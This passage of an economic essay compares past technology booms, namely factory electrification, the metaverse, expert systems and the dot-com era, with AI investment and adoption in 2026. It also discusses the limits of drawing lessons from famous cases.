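Electric power shows how long a useful technology can take to raise measured output. The economic historian Paul David used it in a 1990 article to explain the productivity paradox. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They had a large effect on productivity only in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first stations opened.

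The delay came mostly from the way factories used the motors. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts along the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners who first switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts. They saved some fuel but ran the factory as before. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few owners wanted to scrap a working steam plant, so the change had to wait for old equipment to wear out. It also required cheaper electricity and engineers who knew how to design the new factories.

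David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to electric motors. Other things changed in that decade too, so the share is uncertain, and David warned against taking the comparison with computers too literally. The history fits the productivity J-curve well, but it does not show that every technology with disappointing early results will later raise productivity.

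### The metaverse

In October 2021 Facebook changed its name to Meta and committed to building the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Four months later Gartner predicted that by 2026 a quarter of the world's people, about two billion, would spend at least an hour a day there.

By the autumn of 2022, Meta's virtual world, Horizon Worlds, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, according to internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal. Meta's original target was 500,000 by the end of that year. Most visitors did not come back after the first month. The division that makes Meta's headsets and virtual worlds lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025, though part of that money went into smart glasses, which have sold better.

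Counting games such as Roblox as part of the metaverse makes the forecast look less absurd, but Roblox's daily users, more than 100 million in 2025, are a small fraction of two billion. Roblox also opened in 2006 and owed little to the promotion of 2021. ACT Wiki's *Gartner Hype Cycle*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, groups the metaverse with blockchain as technologies that seemed compelling and never reached the mainstream. Meta could afford advertising, a new company name and cheap headsets, but people tried the product and left, as the theory of experience goods predicts when a product disappoints.

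### The four cases side by side

| | Was the benefit real? | How long did it take to show? | Who lost money? | What happened to use after the fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Yes, in narrow tasks | A few years at Digital | Makers of specialized computers, AI software firms and their investors | Most systems fell out of use by 1992; rules engines survived |
| Dot-com | Yes | Immediately for many users, years for most online shops | Shareholders, telecom companies and their lenders | It kept growing |
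| Factory electrification | Yes, and very large | About 40 years | Investors in power companies, in the crash after 1929 | Homes and factories went on electrifying |
| Metaverse | Little sign of it outside games | It has not yet | Mainly Meta's shareholders | It never became large |

In these cases, how much people used a product after the fall depended on whether it was still worth its price at the time. Buyers could not have judged this from share prices, since Pets.com and Amazon both lost most of their market value within about two years of each other.

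### How AI in 2026 compares

Like the internet in 2000, AI has attracted huge investment and real users, but it is spreading faster. ChatGPT passed a billion active users less than four years after its launch, while the whole internet reached a billion users around 2005, more than a decade after the web opened to the public. ChatGPT had an easier start, since its users already had the phones and internet connections they needed.

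Fibre-optic cable can work for decades, whereas AI chips may be outdated in five years or less. A crash in AI investment would therefore leave later users with less cheap equipment than the telecom crash did, apart from the buildings and their power supply. Gartner (2026) calculates that data-center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending, financing costs and a 12 percent return. It estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be exposed to *impairment*, meaning that its owners would have to write down its value in their accounts.

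A fall in share prices could also reduce AI use more than it reduced internet use, because investors' money pays for part of AI use. However, people can run AI models with public weights on ordinary rented computers, even if the company that trained them closes.

Expert systems most resemble current AI in how companies adopt them. The reasons Gill gives for firms abandoning them, such as poor acceptance by users and lack of planning for maintenance, could apply to any AI tool bought in a hurry. The technology is very different, however. Engineers improved an expert system by adding rules by hand, and each new rule made the next one harder to add, whereas language models have improved rapidly across many tasks at once. A firm that gave up on a chatbot in 2024 because it made too many mistakes therefore has much more reason to try again than a firm that gave up on an expert system in 1988.

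That speed also complicates the comparison with electric motors. Offices can change their procedures faster than manufacturers can rebuild factories, so the delay should be shorter than 40 years. But a motor installed in 1920 did roughly the same job in 1930, while a procedure designed around an AI assistant that needs a person to check every paragraph may be wasteful two years later. Some firms could end up reorganizing repeatedly.

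People use AI far more than they used the metaverse. Meta could not attract 500,000 monthly visitors to its virtual world, Horizon Worlds, while hundreds of millions of people return to chatbots, many of them for personal tasks. Particular AI products could still fail to attract enough users, as Horizon Worlds did, especially those that people mostly encounter through bundles and free offers.

### The trouble with famous cases

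Four well-known cases cannot show how often technology booms end well, because people remember the technologies that changed the world and a few spectacular flops. Optimistic investors can cite the internet or the Victorian railways, whose shareholders paid for much of the British network, while sceptics can cite carbon nanotubes or the 3D printers once expected in every home. The Economist argues that cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without a comparable slump. Such cases rarely come up in discussions of bubbles because nothing dramatic happened.

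Writers also disagree about which busts occurred. The Economist counts an "AI winter" in the 1970s, a period when interest and money dried up. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that AI research grew steadily in the 1970s and that the real winter came in the late 1980s.

The Economist's estimate that four in ten technologies recover from the trough is a better starting point than any single case because it draws on a long list. But the list includes only technologies that Gartner's analysts chose to chart, and few of those had a billion users when opinion turned against them. A fairer record would include every technology that attracted more than, for example, $1 billion of investment in a given year, including those now forgotten, and track its sales, users and investors' returns for 20 years. Researchers would have to draw up the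 list before they knew the outcomes. On a list drawn up in 2003, for example, video on demand would have counted as a failure for a while.
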